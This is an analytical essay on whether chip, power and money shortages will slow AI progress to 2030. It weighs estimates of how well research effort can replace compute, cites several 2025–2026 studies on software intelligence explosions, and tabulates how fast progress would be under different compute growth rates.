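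The white paper called more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030, a figure that already looks low. The AI chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would have needed about 30 GW. If computing power keeps tripling and chips become 40% more efficient each year, power demand will grow 2.1-fold a year and pass 100 GW during 2027. The long waits for turbines and grid connections are one reason growth might slow, but it would have to slow sharply for the 2030 figure to be right.

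Bengio and colleagues reviewed the limits in February 2026 and concluded that chips, power and data would probably not stop growth at current rates before 2030. They give two figures for that growth, a 125-fold increase in training computation by 2030 and a roughly 3,000-fold one. Fivefold growth for three years gives 125, while five years of it gives 3,125, so the figures differ only in how long the growth lasts. They assess chips, power and money as follows:

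- Chips: current trends require 10,000 times GPT-4's training computation by 2030, and one analysis finds that chip production could support 100,000 times.
- Power: new generation in the United States, and links between data centres in different regions, should be enough for training runs of about 10 GW.
- Money: the largest runs cost about $500 million in computing and the next generation will cost $1–10 billion, which investors may refuse to pay if revenue disappoints.

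Bengio and colleagues treat money as the most doubtful of these. The conclusion about chips also assumes that one company can hold 10–40% of the world's AI chips, so it relies on the same room for growth that Epoch AI expects to run out. That conclusion covers only the largest training runs, and a shortage could still leave far fewer chips for experiments and users.

Their forecast of AI capabilities has been less accurate than the hardware forecasts. Extending the trend of the previous six years, they expected AI to complete software projects lasting hours by 2027–2028 and days by 2030, with an 80% success rate. By April 2026, on some optimisation problems, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was beating human researchers who had up to 40 hours. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers have since used AI to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming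 language in under two weeks. These tests do not measure an 80% success rate, so the comparison is loose, but AI reached work lasting days about four years early. Since hardware grew roughly as expected, better training methods and more computation per answer probably explain most of the difference.

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which AI progress to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Limited access to computing power is a possible cause of the first two. Progress in 2026 has already exceeded the stalling scenario, in which abilities stay near their 2025 level.

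### Whether research effort can replace chips

A developer that cannot get more chips can still hire more researchers, or have AI systems do more of the research. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be computing power for research and L research effort, each set to 1 today. If both matter equally, economists usually write research output as

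output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and when it is above 1, they are substitutes. Now let research effort rise tenfold while computing power stays fixed:

- σ = 0.5: output = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 1.8
- σ = 1: output = √10 ≈ 3.2
- σ = 2: output = (½ + ½ × √10)² ≈ 4.3

The gap between these results becomes much wider if AI systems raise research effort a thousandfold.

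| Elasticity | Effort × 10 | Effort × 1,000 | Highest possible output with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and research effort is 0.5, a developer gets nearly all the possible gains from added effort by increasing it tenfold, and after that only more chips help much. If the elasticity is 2, the developer could keep making progress through a long chip shortage by adding AI researchers.

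Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They looked at how the research computing power each company bought per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and computing per employee rises by 2%, the elasticity is 2. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

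One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers is 2.58, which would make them close substitutes. Replacing computing power with the number of experiments a developer can run at the scale of its largest model changes the estimate to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

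Both results come from the same spending. If the price of computing halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. Developers spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If researchers need computing power regardless of experiment size, developers were spending more of their budgets on an input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that it can substitute for other inputs. If researchers need full-sized experiments, developers were spending more of their budgets on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not replace it.

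The data are not enough to determine which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how a company divided its computing, which put OpenAI's spending on research at a third of its spending on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was different but constant, this would matter little, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption also means that the number of full-sized experiments each company could run barely varies, though the second estimate is meant to study the effect of that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption "could be badly wrong".

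### Replies to the bottleneck argument

This elasticity matters most to people who expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without new hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that predates Whitfill and Wu's paper, argues that a shortage of chips would not stop one in its early stages. Sceptics had used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies that unlimited research effort could speed up progress at most about sixfold.

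Forethought considers a limit below ten implausible, because AI researchers have options that a washing-machine factory lacks. They can test ideas on smaller models, end failing experiments early and improve every part of the software. They can also become smarter, and estimates based on the number of workers leave this out. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers compared a company whose researchers were all as good as its median employee with one whose researchers were all as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second company would progress six times as fast.

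Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, an elasticity of −0.10, is based on full-sized experiments. Forethought's best argument against it is that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips. If the elasticity were near zero, no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. This makes −0.10 hard to believe, although an elasticity somewhat below 1 would still fit the history.

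The note puts the most likely elasticity between 0.83 and 1, a range in which compute bottlenecks slow progress only after research effort has grown many thousandfold. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training computation 100,000-fold within a year. It describes itself as a rough note in which its author has limited confidence.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more doubtful. They assume an elasticity of 1 but give computing power two-thirds of the weight. A rise in research effort alone then has only a third of the effect of a rise in both inputs, which is enough to push the return on research below the level at which each improvement would lead to an equal or larger one. They suggest measuring the elasticity directly by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. *Efficiency vs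 Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems replacing human researchers but leaves the matter open, because it covers only whether AI can do the thinking and excludes shortages of chips for training and experiments.

### When AI does the research

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, approached the question in a way that avoids estimating the elasticity. They asked whether AI progress could accelerate with chips, staff and data held fixed. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and reasoned in three steps:

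1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been growing about threefold a year, so 1% more effort brings about 1% better algorithms.
2. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise a model's score by about 0.065 points.
3. For progress to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, which is about 15% per point.

They then compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, though they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

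The threshold is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper lists other estimates, including a recent one of tenfold a year when all improvements are counted. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the measured 9%. But research effort has probably been growing faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. The result is therefore reasonable but not strong evidence that AI could not yet keep accelerating without more hardware.

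AI agents that help with research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. During a shortage, running agents leaves fewer chips for experiments. Agents also seem to run out of useful ideas quickly. When the evaluation group METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing. People's early gains cost more, about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly.

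Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about scaling up research. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years and a lot of money. A company with enough chips could run 18 times as many AI researchers within weeks. They concede that these AI researchers would still have to wait for the results of ever larger experiments.

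### Better algorithms in place of more chips

Algorithms already do much of the work that additional chips would otherwise do. Estimates of the annual reduction in the computation needed to train a model of given ability range from twofold to sixfold, with threefold the most common figure. Genewein and colleagues combine this with the other two sources of growth. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, and spending on them grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the three gives growth in effective computing power of

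1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year

If spending stopped growing, chips and algorithms would together still improve 4.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year, so work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Efficiency relieves the shortage most directly in serving users, because a company can run the same tasks for more people on the same chips. Agents reduce this benefit because they use far more computation per request than chatbots.

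Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In other words, many of the best ideas help only at scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that a model's ability is its training computation multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, and that quality above the level of computation adds nothing. A developer with 10 units of computation that improves its algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles its result from 50 to 100, but improving them further to 20 adds nothing until it has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found ideas that suit large models because they expected to build them, and that in a long shortage they might look for ideas that suit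 small ones.

How much a shortage slows progress therefore depends on whether algorithms keep improving. The table assumes that progress follows the logarithm of effective computing power, as Altman's rule of thumb and the relation between computation and Epoch AI's index both suggest. It also assumes that in a normal year a developer's computing power grows fourfold and its algorithms improve threefold.

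| Growth in computing power | Pace of progress if algorithms still improve threefold | Pace if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 100% | 100% |
| Threefold | 88% | 79% |
| Twofold | 72% | 50% |
| None | 44% | 0% |

Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, their compute growth would fall from fourfold to about threefold a year if world supply keeps growing at its 2025 rate. On these assumptions, their progress would slow by 12–21%, so a year's progress would take about 14 to 15 months. If power or memory shortages limited growth in world supply to twofold a year, the same progress would take between 17 months and two years.
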